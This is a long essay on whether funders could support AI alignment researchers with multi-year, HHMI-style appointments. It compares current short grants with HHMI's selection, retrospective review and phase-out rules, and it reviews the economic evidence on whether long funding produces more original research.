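# Long-Term Appointments for Alignment Researchers on the HHMI Investigator Model

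## Project grants, long appointments and how alignment research is funded

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. AI companies employ many alignment researchers. Others work in universities, in nonprofits or independently, and rely mostly on grants. Grants to independent researchers usually last a year or less.

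The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, employs some biologists for renewable seven-year terms, lets them choose their research and judges them afterwards on what they did. A funder could try the same with alignment researchers, but it would be difficult because few people can judge the work without having some stake in it, a handful of donors supply most of the money, and researchers disagree about what counts as progress.

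A *project grant* funds a stated piece of work, with a plan and usually deliverables. If the plan looks wrong by the third month, the researcher has to continue with it or renegotiate with the funder. A *person-based appointment* commits the funder to paying a named researcher for several years. The funder relies on the researcher's judgement, so the researcher can choose what to work on and change direction without asking permission.

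Real schemes mix funding for projects with funding for people. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gave small grants to individuals from 2017 until it closed in 2026, took applications for projects but often paid for people. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, describes a $40,680 grant to Gabriel Mukobi for nine months of a master's degree at Stanford. Some of the fund's managers doubted the research Mukobi proposed, but they funded him because the proposal mattered less to them than training a promising researcher. David Udell received $80,000 for a year of full-time technical alignment research, with no project named in the published description. Two other grantees received $14,880 each for a study they had already done, which is closer to HHMI's way of judging researchers than to an ordinary project proposal. These grants differ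 from an appointment mainly in that they cover less time.

### A field that does not agree on its problems

Alignment is a *pre-paradigmatic* field, which means its researchers do not yet agree on its central problems, methods or standards of success. Researchers in such a field tend to organize their work around *research agendas*, which are connected lines of work based on shared assumptions about what the problem is and how it might be solved.

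The assumptions can conflict sharply. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, funds work towards two goals, which it sets out in *Our priority research areas*. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and the other is to design systems that do not try. A researcher working on the first goal assumes the system may be hostile and works on the barriers around it. Much of that work is a backup if the second goal is achievable, but otherwise the barriers are most of the protection available.

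Three of the projects in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* show how far apart the starting points are:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible. The assumption is that much of the danger comes from systems that pursue goals, and that a useful system can do without most of that.
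- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris start from AI systems that adapt to the people and rules around them. They want to design the rules, including what a system remembers and what it forgets.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford look earlier, at training. Today's optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers) make it hard to predict which solution a model will settle on, so they are testing one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution.

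A funder can back all three at once, and UK AISI does. But researchers who disagree about agency would be poor judges of whether the other had spent seven years well. Someone who thinks agency is the root problem will see clever incentives for agents as a partial fix for systems that nobody should have built. Someone who thinks useful systems will inevitably be agents will see Scientist AI as a safe design that few will deploy.

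People can still disagree about the value of alignment research after the results are published. Zhang and colleagues give the example of sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a neural network's internal activity into pieces that a person can interpret. Independent researchers, some of them on LTFF grants, and a team at Anthropic published work on the technique at around the same time. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, counted both among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety who saw a draft objected strongly, arguing that only Anthropic's work gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but was not wholly convinced, and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it.

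### How researchers outside the companies are paid

Short grants go back to the field's early days. *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017) offered about $120,000 from an alignment researcher's own philanthropic budget for independent work, at $10,000 a month for one to twelve months. A first application had to be shorter than a page. Longer grants were possible only in particularly compelling cases.

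The LTFF started in the same year and worked on a larger scale. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, puts its lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 a grant. That total includes work on pandemics and various community projects as well as alignment. In the fund's detailed list for May 2023 to March 2024, the stipends for technical research mostly run from two to twelve months. Simon Lermen received $13,000, including computing costs, for three months' work on whether language models evade shutdown. Nicky Pochinkov received $71,695 and Samuel Brown $82,298, each for twelve months. Bilal Chughtai received $48,084 in August 2023 for a six-month interpretability project and a second grant of $42,460 in October. A researcher could live on successive grants for a while, but each one required a new decision.

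Grant lengths had not changed much by late 2024. *The Grant Decision Boundary* lists lightly fictionalized applications that the LTFF had narrowly accepted or rejected. One is for a six-month stipend of $60,000 for independent research on deception in language models. Another, for $65,000, covers three people for three months each. The only multi-year case is a PhD, at $175,000 for three years. A PhD student costs less per year than the independent researcher and has a university, a supervisor and a degree at the end, so a three-year commitment is an easier decision.

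The fund then closed. Parikh (2026), in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, gives several reasons, the simplest being that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Another was that unusual or legally complex grants, including grants to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Parikh ended up considering a narrower range of grants as a result. If even a six-month stipend can cause these problems, a funder considering seven-year appointments should work out early who will legally employ the researchers.

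Individuals can still apply elsewhere. The LTFF's successor makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely goes above $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It aims to get new things started, and Lundin argues that the field now lacks organizations that can hire people and absorb money. Most of the LTFF's pending applications went to a new platform on which several donors share applications and split the cost of grants. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, planned a funding round every three months and expected the first to give out $15 million to $25 million, far more than the LTFF ever had in a year. Although the platform's rules allow donors to use it for long commitments, it is set up for frequent decisions.

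Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, runs a programme for people moving into work on catastrophic risks. Mathieu Putz, who worked on it, said in 2024 that its grants are one-off by default and mostly shorter than a year, with PhDs the main exception. When the programme pays for independent research, staff sometimes tell the grantee that renewal is unlikely.

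Seniority can help a researcher get continued funding, but only to a limited extent. Abram Demski, an established researcher on AI safety and decision theory, secured money in 2025 for both that year and the next. In early 2026, Demski was already inviting donors to fund 2027 in *Understanding Trust Project Update*. These donors are paying for a known person's continued research, which is close to a person-based appointment, but the funding covers only a year or two at a time.

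Larger sums go to projects. The biggest recent example is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with other governments, AI companies and philanthropies. Its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The average is around £450,000. Grantees can also get computing credits and help from an alignment researcher at the institute. OpenAI put in $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), arguing in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organization can make advanced AI safe. OpenAI uses "independent" to mean outside the leading AI companies, which includes professors at Yale and MIT as well as people working from home.

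To select its project grants, UK AISI scored more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants then worked with the institute's staff on their budgets, their execution plans and their account of how the work would lead to safer AI, before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. Team capability was only one of the five criteria, and a researcher who could promise only to work on the problem for some years would have had little to put in the execution plan.

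The UK government announced the first awards on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and promised a second round, which UK AISI expected to open that summer. Applications are closed, and UK AISI now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. Even a researcher who did well in the first round therefore can't plan on a second.

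### The case for longer support

The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey has argued for grants of two to five years. When Carey wrote, individuals normally received about twelve months of funding, even if they were very capable. Longer grants would mean fewer applications to write and review, and would let people plan further ahead. Carey's main argument is career security, which people value more as they get older, and even more if they want children. Providing that security may also cost funders little. Some researchers have gone years without a refusal and would probably return money they did not need, so making them reapply every year saves the funder almost nothing and leaves them unsure of next year's income.

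Saving time on applications is probably the weakest argument for long appointments. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher making about $90,000 a year, reported in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that each grant application took about a day and that answers came back in about a month. Two or three applications a year would then take only two or three days, though Wentworth was already established and a newcomer may well need longer. The damage to planning seems more serious. Where decisions are slow, a researcher on a one-year grant has to apply again months before the money runs out, and so needs something to show after about six months. That makes it unwise to start on a problem that will take three years.

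Short grants also favour work that is easy to explain, because a funder who pays for a plan has to understand it, and researchers know this when they choose what to propose. Suppose a funder wants projects in the top tenth for both value and ease of explanation. If the two qualities are unrelated, only one project in a hundred qualifies, and nine in ten of the most valuable projects are rejected. It is unclear whether they are unrelated. The loss would be smaller if clear thinkers produce work that is both better and easier to explain. It would be larger if the best ideas in an unsettled field sound strange at first, and there is some reason to fear that they do.

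However, long commitments limit a funder's freedom to change its mind. A funder with $300,000 can support one senior researcher for three years, or support them for one year and keep $200,000 for whoever looks best in the second and third, possibly someone who hadn't entered the field when the first grant began. Grantees are not the best people to ask about this tradeoff because they benefit from long grants. Many funders also raise their money a year at a time, so they could not promise five years of support. But short grants also limit a funder's options, because people with mortgages or small children may never apply, and the funder does not find out whom it missed.

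Part of the disagreement is about whether funding continues by default, more than how long it lasts. A one-year contract gives more legal protection than a job with two weeks' notice, yet many people prefer the job because it continues unless somebody ends it, with no need to reapply. A funder could also continue support by default, with regular conversations and a decent notice period, without guaranteeing five years of pay. Neither side's arguments include data on whether the research gets better.

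### Working alone or in an organization

Some grantmakers would prefer most researchers to work for an organization, which supplies mentors, colleagues who notice mistakes early, computing power and a career that can continue after a project fails. On this view, a stipend is good for a trial period in which someone produces work to show employers, and a funder should pay for long independent work only when no organization would suit the researcher. The LTFF's managers disagreed about this but weighed it in particular cases. Zhang and colleagues report that, when considering Mukobi's master's degree, the managers thought university life was less taxing personally than independent research, since it tends to offer more social support and better safeguards for mental health. They also noted that Mukobi might get less mentoring relevant to alignment there than at a specialist programme.

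Defenders of independent work reply that there are too few jobs. Entry-level posts in AI safety draw so many applicants that a rejection is weak evidence of whether someone could have done good research. The founders of today's alignment organizations had no alignment mentors. Employers, including universities, have their own agendas and pressures, so if everyone joins existing institutions, the field may get more of what those institutions already do.

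The sparse autoencoder work provides some support for each side. People on small grants, without a large employer, produced research that at least some experts admired. Zhang believed that Anthropic then hired some of them to continue it, which is how a good stipend should end according to the trial-period view.

The case for joining an organization seems strong to me for beginners, because they mostly lack feedback, which a longer grant does not supply. It is weaker for someone with ten years of good work and a clear idea of what to do next. A researcher can also hold a long appointment while working in an organization. HHMI's biologists keep their laboratories at universities while HHMI pays them, and an alignment researcher could likewise work at a *host institution*, a university or nonprofit where the appointee works while another body pays the salary.

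A funder that wanted to make such appointments would first have to decide whom to choose and whose opinion of the candidates to trust. It would then have to decide how many years an appointment lasts, who the employer is, and how much money to provide for computing and staff on top of the salary. It would need a way to review the work at the end and a plan for the people it does not renew. It would also have to decide how free an appointee should be to displease the funder.

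## How HHMI appoints, reviews and releases its investigators

HHMI's slogan, used in *Scientific Research* and elsewhere, is "people, not projects". It appoints biologists to renewable terms and calls them *HHMI investigators*. In the mid-1990s, new investigators got three, five or seven years depending on their academic rank, according to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009). Terms later settled at five years. The group HHMI chose in 2018 was the first to start on seven-year terms, as the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute (2018) reported. *Incentives and Creativity* also found that HHMI investigators published more highly cited work than similar scientists on federal grants.

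### Getting in

Applicants now need at least seven years in an independent faculty post, and HHMI sets no upper limit on career stage. The rules for the 2024 round were narrower. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2022), applicants needed more than 5 but no more than 15 years of professional experience after their training. They also had to hold a tenured or tenure-track post at an eligible American institution and lead at least one national, peer-reviewed grant that ran for three years or more. So before HHMI looked at a candidate, a university had hired them and another funder's reviewers had approved their work, at no cost to HHMI.

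Universities once had a larger role in choosing candidates, because in the 1990s each could nominate only a few people. HHMI let scientists apply directly in competitions in 2006 and 2007, according to *HHMI funds for early faculty* (2008), and then kept the practice. By 2019, anyone eligible at more than 200 institutions could apply, and no institution had a quota (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open*, 2019). Reviewers have many more applications to read as a result. In 2013 they cut 1,155 applicants to 59 semifinalists and then to 27 investigators. In 2018 HHMI took 19 of 675 applicants. Both rounds accepted between 2% and 3% of applicants.

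The application is fairly short. For the 2013 round, HHMI asked for a CV, 250 words on past achievements, up to 3,000 words on current and planned research, and 250 words on what the appointment would add. Applicants also sent five papers with a paragraph on the significance of each. Only semifinalists needed references, and they needed only two. In the 2024 round, applications closed in March 2023 and HHMI picked semifinalists that November. The semifinalists recorded a talk, then gave a brief presentation at an online symposium in March 2024 and took questions from HHMI's advisory panel, according to Caltech's *2024 HHMI Investigator Competition*. The appointments began in September 2024, almost eighteen months after the deadline.

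Applicants do not have to promise particular results. At UC Davis' *HHMI Application Strategy Workshop* (2026), HHMI-funded scientists advised applicants to describe two or three broad research directions, each about as large as one ordinary federal project grant, and to write as though the money came without conditions. Applicants can admit that an approach is unproven and may fail, but their preliminary data should show that the laboratory has the skills to try it.

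Applicants do have to show that they matter to their field. HHMI uses a "deletion test" to consider whether somebody else would answer the same questions at about the same time if the applicant did not exist. If so, the case for the appointment is weak, however good the papers are. Azoulay and colleagues describe a similar criterion in the 1990s, when HHMI's juries looked for a high-impact paper written without the candidate's former supervisor. The juries also treated federal grants as a sign that a candidate could manage a laboratory. But when Azoulay and colleagues checked who was appointed, the number of hit papers was a strong predictor and the amount of grant money was not.

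Open applications have not spread the appointments very evenly. Montanari (2024), in *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program*, counted 22 investigators at Stanford and 21 at Berkeley, while 20 institutions had just one each. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist outside the programme, complained that most new investigators had trained in the laboratory of an existing one. That could mean either that HHMI's laboratories attract the best students or that reviewers favour people they know. HHMI planned to reserve its next round, then due in late 2025, for institutions with at most one investigator. UC Davis now lists the next competition as opening in September 2027 and describes eligibility only by career stage. It also says the programme recruits every five years, so a biologist who misses the 2027 round may have to wait until 2032.

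### The terms of the job

HHMI appointed 26 investigators in the 2024 round, each with about $11 million over seven years, or roughly $1.6 million a year. Each appointment was worth about $8 million in 2018 and $9 million in 2021. Tenn notes in *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced* that the 2021 sum covered salary and benefits as well as the laboratory budget. In addition to this funding, investigators can ask HHMI for expensive equipment.

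An investigator legally works for HHMI but remains a professor at the host institution and stays in the same building. HHMI signs a collaboration agreement with each host and pays it an occupancy fee for the laboratory space. Some of the laboratory's staff work for HHMI and others for the host. Investigators assign their inventions to HHMI, which transfers them to the host but keeps the right to use them for research. HHMI also sets investigators' salaries. Since 2018 it has used a single scale that accounts for experience, degrees and region, so a wealthy university cannot supplement a prominent investigator's research pay.

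HHMI requires investigators to spend 75% of their professional time on research, which leaves 25% for teaching, committees and administration. Under HHMI's *Administrative Service, Leadership Roles, and Salary Supplementation*, an investigator may chair a department or head an institute within the host institution but may not become a dean, provost or university president. HHMI also generally doesn't let investigators take executive posts at other nonprofits. These bigger jobs take too much time and can put an investigator in charge of an institution that HHMI does business with. The host may pay extra for approved administrative work, up to a third of the HHMI salary, or $60,000 on a salary of $180,000.

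Investigators may accept other funding, within limits. Panellists at the UC Davis workshop said that HHMI does not formally bar investigators from holding federal grants alongside its support, and one of them had held such grants continuously since 2009. A company may also fund work in an investigator's laboratory if the arrangement meets HHMI's conditions. But HHMI's *Funding Arrangements with Nonprofit, Individual, and Governmental Sources* rules out deals that give an outside funder ownership of an invention or control over selling it. Investigators cannot take their appointment to a company.

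HHMI pays its investigators' salaries, research budgets and rent, which makes them very cheap professors for a university to hire. To prevent bidding wars, HHMI used to make investigators resign if they moved to another university during their first appointment. Azoulay and colleagues excluded three investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 from their study because the three had withdrawn voluntarily. One had wanted to change institution during the first term, another had gone to an institution with no HHMI relationship, and the third had taken a top university post.

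The current version, in HHMI's *Laboratory Head Transfers*, is a little less strict. Investigators can normally move once they have passed a review and started a second term, and then only once every seven years. The new host must offer a tenured or tenure-track post and may not pay a signing bonus. Moves for family or medical reasons are exempt from the waiting periods. An investigator who wants to move sooner can ask for an early review after five years, but anyone who fails it starts the two-year phase-out at once and gets about seven years of support in total, compared with about nine for someone who fails the normal review.

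### Renewal

HHMI decides renewals by *retrospective review*, based mainly on work already done rather than on a new proposal. Stern (2019), in *How HHMI Evaluates Science*, lists what the investigator provides: a research report, the five most significant papers with a short statement on the impact of each, and an account of mentoring and service. In the 1990s the written packet also included a short research proposal for the next five years. The investigator then presents past work and future plans in person and answers questions, so someone with a strong record but no ideas for future work could presumably still be denied renewal.

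The investigators in Azoulay and colleagues' sample published 29 articles on average in their first five years, so the limit of five papers meant that reviewers saw about a sixth of them. An investigator therefore gains little from splitting one result into three papers, and can leave a failed project out of the packet. Stern also says that the number of papers, the journals they appeared in and the amount of grant money should not count.

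HHMI keeps its own investigators off the review panels. Some reviewers are long-serving members and others are experts brought in for particular cases. HHMI also evaluates its reviewers. The panels advise HHMI's leadership, which makes the decision. Investigators can receive the reviewers' opinions as a grade. When HHMI renewed the neuroscientist Edwin Chapman's appointment for another seven years in 2022, the department's announcement, *Chapman receives HHMI Renewal* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2022), said that Chapman had received an "A".

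Among the investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. About 85 of every 100 therefore passed the first review, and about 61 passed both (100 × 0.845 × 0.717). If the same rates held under today's seven-year terms, about 61 of 100 new investigators would still have their appointments after fourteen years.

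The first review also seems to have been gentler. Investigators told Azoulay and colleagues that reviewers at that stage cared more about whether they had started risky new projects than about what they had achieved. Consistent with this, a stronger record made renewal significantly more likely at the second review but not at the first. Very highly cited papers mattered about twice as much as the total number of papers. However, the percentages match only 11 failures among 71 people at the first review and 17 among 60 at the second, so a real link between achievement and renewal at the first review could be hard to detect.

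Those investigators were also appointed under different rules. Their universities had nominated them, and most had five-year terms. A seven-year term gives reviewers more work to judge, which could make them more confident about ending an appointment or more likely to find something they like. The rules on papers have changed too. For papers submitted from January 2026, HHMI's *Immediate Access to Research* makes the latest preprint (the version scientists post publicly themselves) the official version for reviews, even if a journal later publishes the article. The UC Davis panellists said that applicants may not name journals in their applications or slides. Reviewers therefore have to judge the paper itself, which takes more expertise than recognising a famous journal.

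### Leaving

If HHMI decides after a review not to renew an investigator's appointment, the investigator enters a *phase-out*, a fixed period of continued pay and research money. HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options* sets the standard period at two years. During that time the investigator remains an HHMI employee on full salary and benefits, the laboratory keeps its existing budget, and HHMI keeps paying the host for the space. The phase-out is meant to give the investigator time to find other funding and adjust the size of the laboratory.

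In practice, investigators get more than two years' notice. HHMI gives the example of a term that runs from September 2025 to August 2032, with a review in November 2031. If that review went badly, the phase-out would begin only when the term ended, and the last pay would come in August 2034, almost three years after the review. Because the review comes before the term ends, the reviewers would be judging about six years of work.

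This commits a funder to at least nine years per appointment unless the appointee leaves early. At the 2024 rate of $1.6 million a year, nine years cost about $14 million. HHMI treats the two extra years as part of the original promise, and the announcement of the 2018 group described them as guaranteed.

Investigators who have passed at least two reviews can skip the next one and request a phase-out of up to five years on the same salary and budget. HHMI must approve the request, based on nearly the same written materials as a normal review but without the talk. Investigators must ask at least a year before the review date, and they cannot change their minds once the request is complete. If they go through the review instead and fail, they get only the standard two years.

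An investigator who declines the review is guaranteed five more years of funding. One who takes it and passes gets seven more years and then a phase-out of at least two, so at least nine in all, and one who fails gets two. If the chance of passing is *p*, the expected number of years from taking the review is at least 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than five when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. The pass rate at the second review in the 1990s was 72%, so most investigators who cared only about years of funding should probably have taken the review. But someone near retirement, with students to see through their degrees, might reasonably prefer the guaranteed five years. Letting investigators decline the review also spares HHMI some painful decisions about distinguished people whose best work is behind them.

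At the end of a standard phase-out, an investigator with at least $100,000 unspent can ask HHMI to give up to $500,000 of it to the host for their continued research. An investigator who leaves at least nine months early can ask for a gift of the remaining budget and base salary, up to $1.5 million. The host may not deduct overheads from either gift, and the five-year phase-out doesn't include gifts. Without these rules, an investigator who found new funding six months into the phase-out would have good reason to stay on HHMI's payroll and spend the budget.

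### A separate scheme for newer faculty

Biologists who are too early in their careers for the investigator programme can apply to the Freeman Hrabowski Scholars scheme, which HHMI launched in 2022. It takes faculty with up to seven years' experience and, from 2026, people within two years of seeking a first faculty post. Like investigators, scholars are HHMI employees with laboratories at their own institutions. They are appointed for five years and can have a second five-year term if a progress evaluation goes well, but not a third. According to the UC Davis workshop, the award is $500,000 a year in the first term and $600,000 a year in the second. Scholars must spend 80% of their time on research, slightly more than investigators.

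The most important difference is that a Scholar's appointment has a fixed end. HHMI chooses Scholars for their promise and has less of a record to judge them by, so it limits how long a mistaken choice can last. After ten years, a successful Scholar has enough faculty experience to compete with everyone else for an investigator appointment. HHMI runs the Scholars competition every two years, more than twice as often as the investigator competition, which makes sense for a group with fast turnover. An earlier scheme for new faculty that HHMI announced in 2008 was even simpler, with a single six-year appointment and no renewal.

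### What HHMI borrows from biology

Some of this would transfer easily to alignment research. Any funder could promise seven-year appointments, limit the review to five pieces of work and pay researchers for two years after declining to renew their appointments. Other parts rely on institutions that biology already has and that HHMI did not have to build.

An investigator who loses HHMI's support is usually still a professor, with a department, students and a reason for other funders to take their applications seriously. HHMI requires investigators who move to take a tenured or tenure-track job, so it rarely has to worry about leaving someone unemployed in mid-career. An independent alignment researcher who lost a comparable appointment might have no job to go back to, so two years' notice would help them less. They would also have fewer funders to apply to. During their appointments, HHMI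 investigators continued to apply to the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of American biomedical research, which had a budget of $28.4 billion in 2007.

An established laboratory gives reviewers a body of work that clearly belongs to the candidate, partly because biology has a strong convention that the head of the laboratory is the last author on a paper. It also shows that the candidate can hire, train and manage people before HHMI gives them over a million dollars a year. Many good alignment researchers have never run a group, and several have worked mainly inside companies or small nonprofits where outsiders can't easily tell who had which idea.

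An alignment funder would find HHMI's supply of reviewers the hardest thing to replace. HHMI's Scientific Review Board has more than 30 senior scientists, about a third of whom work outside the United States. Those reviewers know the science but can't easily compete for an appointment that requires an American host. Biology is such a large field that HHMI can exclude all of its own investigators, close to 300 people, and still fill a panel with members of the National Academies. An alignment funder that excluded everyone it paid would lose a large share of the people who understand the work, and many of the rest would work for AI companies or be committed to a rival agenda. The deletion test would also be harder to apply, because it assumes that reviewers agree on which questions need an answer.

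## Does long funding of individuals produce better research?

Long funding probably helps some biologists produce better research, but nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from the funding itself. The best evidence comes from two American programmes, HHMI's and a smaller one at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists in both produced more outstanding papers than comparable scientists on ordinary grants, but both programmes chose people who were likely to do outstanding work anyway. The NIH programme also produced fewer papers per dollar than ordinary grants.

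### Why tolerating failure might help

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) gives a theoretical reason to expect long funding to encourage original work. In its model, a researcher works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The researcher can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method whose chance is unknown, or shirk. The funder sees whether the researcher succeeds but not which option the researcher chose.

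Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be good, succeeding 80% of the time, or a dead end that never succeeds. Its chance of succeeding on the first try is therefore 40%, lower than the conventional method's. But a single success proves that the method is good, so the researcher can use it again with an 80% chance of success. After a failure, the chance that the method is good falls to one in six, and the researcher should go back to the conventional one.

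Two periods of conventional work yield one success on average. Trying the new method first yields 0.4 successes in the first period and 0.62 in the second (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 1.02 in total. The researcher accepts a worse first period in exchange for information that improves the second. More generally, say the conventional method succeeds with probability *p*, and the new one with probability *q* at first and *r* after a success. The new method is worth trying if *q* is at least *p*/(1 + *r* − *p*), which is about 38% here.

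Now suppose the funder dismisses anyone who fails in the first period. The conventional method yields 0.75 successes on average (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) and the new one 0.72 (0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8). A researcher who wants as many successes as possible will choose the conventional method, although the new one was better when the job was safe.

| Expected successes | Two periods, job safe | Two periods, dismissal after an early failure | Seven periods, job safe |
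|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional method throughout | 1.00 | 0.75 | 3.50 |
| New method first, conventional after a failure | 1.02 | 0.72 | 4.12 |

The gain from exploring is only 2% over two periods, because there is little time to use a discovery, but 18% over seven. Manso also points out that exploring gains more over longer horizons, and in teams, where every member can use what one finds out.

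Exploration in Manso's model requires the researcher to learn whether the first attempt worked. Without that feedback, they would have to fix the plan in advance, and using the new method twice would yield only 0.8 successes on average. The feedback helps the researcher decide what to do next, and they are not punished for a bad report. For a funder, this suggests commenting often on an appointee's work while keeping the comments separate from decisions about pay and renewal.

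If the funder pays for a success in the first period, it encourages conventional work, which is more likely to produce one. It is better to wait and pay for two successes in a row, which happen 32% of the time with the new method and 25% of the time with the old one. In some cases the funder should even pay for early failure. If the new method had a 30% chance of success at first and a 70% chance after a success, two successes in a row would be less likely with the new method than with the old (21% against 25%), but a first-period failure would be more likely (70% against 50%). Early failure would then be the better sign that the researcher had tried something new. In Manso's model, however, the researcher never earns anything for failing in the second period.

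The funder also has to make its promise before the work starts, and the researcher has to believe it. Once a researcher has failed, keeping them on may cost more than their expected results are worth, so the funder will be tempted to end the arrangement. A researcher who expects this will avoid risky work. Manso shows that a series of short contracts works as well as a long one for conventional work. For exploration, short contracts always cost more, and sometimes they cannot work, because a bonus for early success leads to conventional work and a bonus for early failure leads to shirking. Manso gives tenure as an example of an arrangement that encourages exploration by protecting people who fail (*Incentives for Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008).

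However, job security isn't always good in this model. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking as well as exploration, so its overall effect depends on which the researcher is more inclined to do. A funder has little reason to worry about shirking if it chooses people who would do research even without pay, but if it chooses badly, it will take seven years to find out.

A different model, by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), supports the opposite policy. According to José Luis Ricón, who writes about science funding on the blog Nintil, funders in this model get the most breakthroughs by funding many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. Ricón objects that the model takes the supply of projects as fixed. If researchers expect early cancellation, they will not propose projects that take a long time to look promising. His objection seems right to me, and it is close to Manso's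 argument about dismissal.

Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. One group received a fixed wage, another a share of the profits throughout, and a third a share of the profits from the second half only, so early losses did not reduce its pay. The third group explored more than the others and was more likely to discover a better strategy. People on the fixed wage could also fail without losing money, but they had no reward for eventual success. A seven-year salary with no serious review at the end would have the same weakness. However, running a simulated lemonade stand for an afternoon is very different from choosing a research career, and the players knew exactly what counted as profit.

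### HHMI investigators against prize winners

Azoulay and colleagues, including Manso, looked for the same effect in real scientists. They compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won early-career prizes and depended on NIH grants. At the time, NIH reviewed researchers more often than HHMI did, required more concrete proposals and was less forgiving of failure.

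Prize winners are a demanding comparison group, but the investigators had stronger publication records even before their appointment. They had published 1.3 times as many papers on average and 2.3 times as many in the top 1% by citation. Simply comparing later careers would therefore have overstated the benefit of HHMI funding.

Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to prize winners who looked more likely to be appointed by HHMI. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from their record, including gender, degree, career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and the number of highly cited papers on which they were last author. In the usual version of this method, the weight is the odds of selection, so a prize winner with a 50% estimated chance counts as one person and someone with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person. They left out scientists with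 no close counterpart in the other group, which reduced the sample to 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

The second step was to compare changes in output instead of levels. If investigators already published more than prize winners before appointment, only the growth in that gap afterward counted as an effect of HHMI. This removes any advantage that stays constant over a career, but not one that would have grown without the appointment.

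On this method, appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% by about 97%. Investigators also beat their earlier citation records more often than the prize winners did. But they also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment.

The flops matter to the argument because they suggest that investigators took more risks. If HHMI had simply picked better scientists, one might expect fewer weak papers. But investigators wrote 39% more papers overall and 35% more flops, so the share of flops hardly changed. Top papers increased much faster than the total, which is a clearer sign of a change.

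Azoulay and colleagues also examined whether the investigators explored new areas. Investigators used newer keywords than the prize winners, changed their keywords more after appointment, and attracted citations from a wider range of journals. The evidence on newer keywords is thin. Ricón points out that the difference in average keyword age was about 0.027 years, or ten days, and was not statistically significant in the simpler version of the analysis. The changes in keywords and the wider range of citing journals are better evidence that the investigators moved into new areas.

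The investigators' lead appeared only four to five years after appointment. This is plausible, because a laboratory needs time to hire people, start a new line of work and publish it. A funder who evaluated such a scheme after three years would probably conclude that it had failed. Most investigators in the sample had five-year terms, so their first review came at about the time the benefits were starting to show. Given this delay, HHMI's leniency at that review and its later move to seven-year terms both make sense.

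These increases are per scientist, not per dollar. HHMI's support is expensive, and if an appointment cost twice as much as ordinary funding, even a doubling of top papers would yield no more of them per dollar. HHMI also gave its investigators more money, more time and the freedom to choose their research. Any of these might have produced the extra papers, and the study cannot separate their effects. A funder that copied the seven-year term on a much smaller budget could not assume it would get the same results.

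### Talent or funding

Ricón accepts that HHMI investigators are better scientists than the prize winners but doubts that the study shows why. The weighting can correct only for what Azoulay and colleagues could measure. HHMI interviewed its candidates and had reviewers read their papers. If HHMI noticed promise that did not yet show in the publication record, the investigators would have outperformed the prize winners even without its support.

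Ricón compares this to picking fund managers. Among the 100 managers with the best results over the past five years, some are skilled and others have been lucky, but their records look the same. Over the next five years, the lucky ones fall back to average while the skilled ones keep doing well. If HHMI's reviewers can tell skill from luck and a statistical model cannot, the weighted prize winners will include more lucky people than the HHMI group does. The data fit this explanation fairly well, because the prize winners published fewer top papers after the date of comparison, a decline the study does not explain.

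The two groups also seem to differ at the top in a way that would be hard to remove by weighting. One investigator had 144 papers in the top 1% by the end of the period. The highest count among prize winners was 38, less than twice the average for investigators, even though there were more than five times as many prize winners as investigators.

Another objection is that the model of HHMI's choices does not predict them well. Its pseudo-R², a measure of how much the model improves on guessing from the overall appointment rate, is only 0.16. This is a problem if the rest of HHMI's decision was good judgement. If it was luck, the study was close to a lottery, which is the best way to find out what an appointment does. Ricón would bet on good judgement. I would too, because HHMI's advisers were some of the best biologists in the country, though I would also expect plenty of luck.

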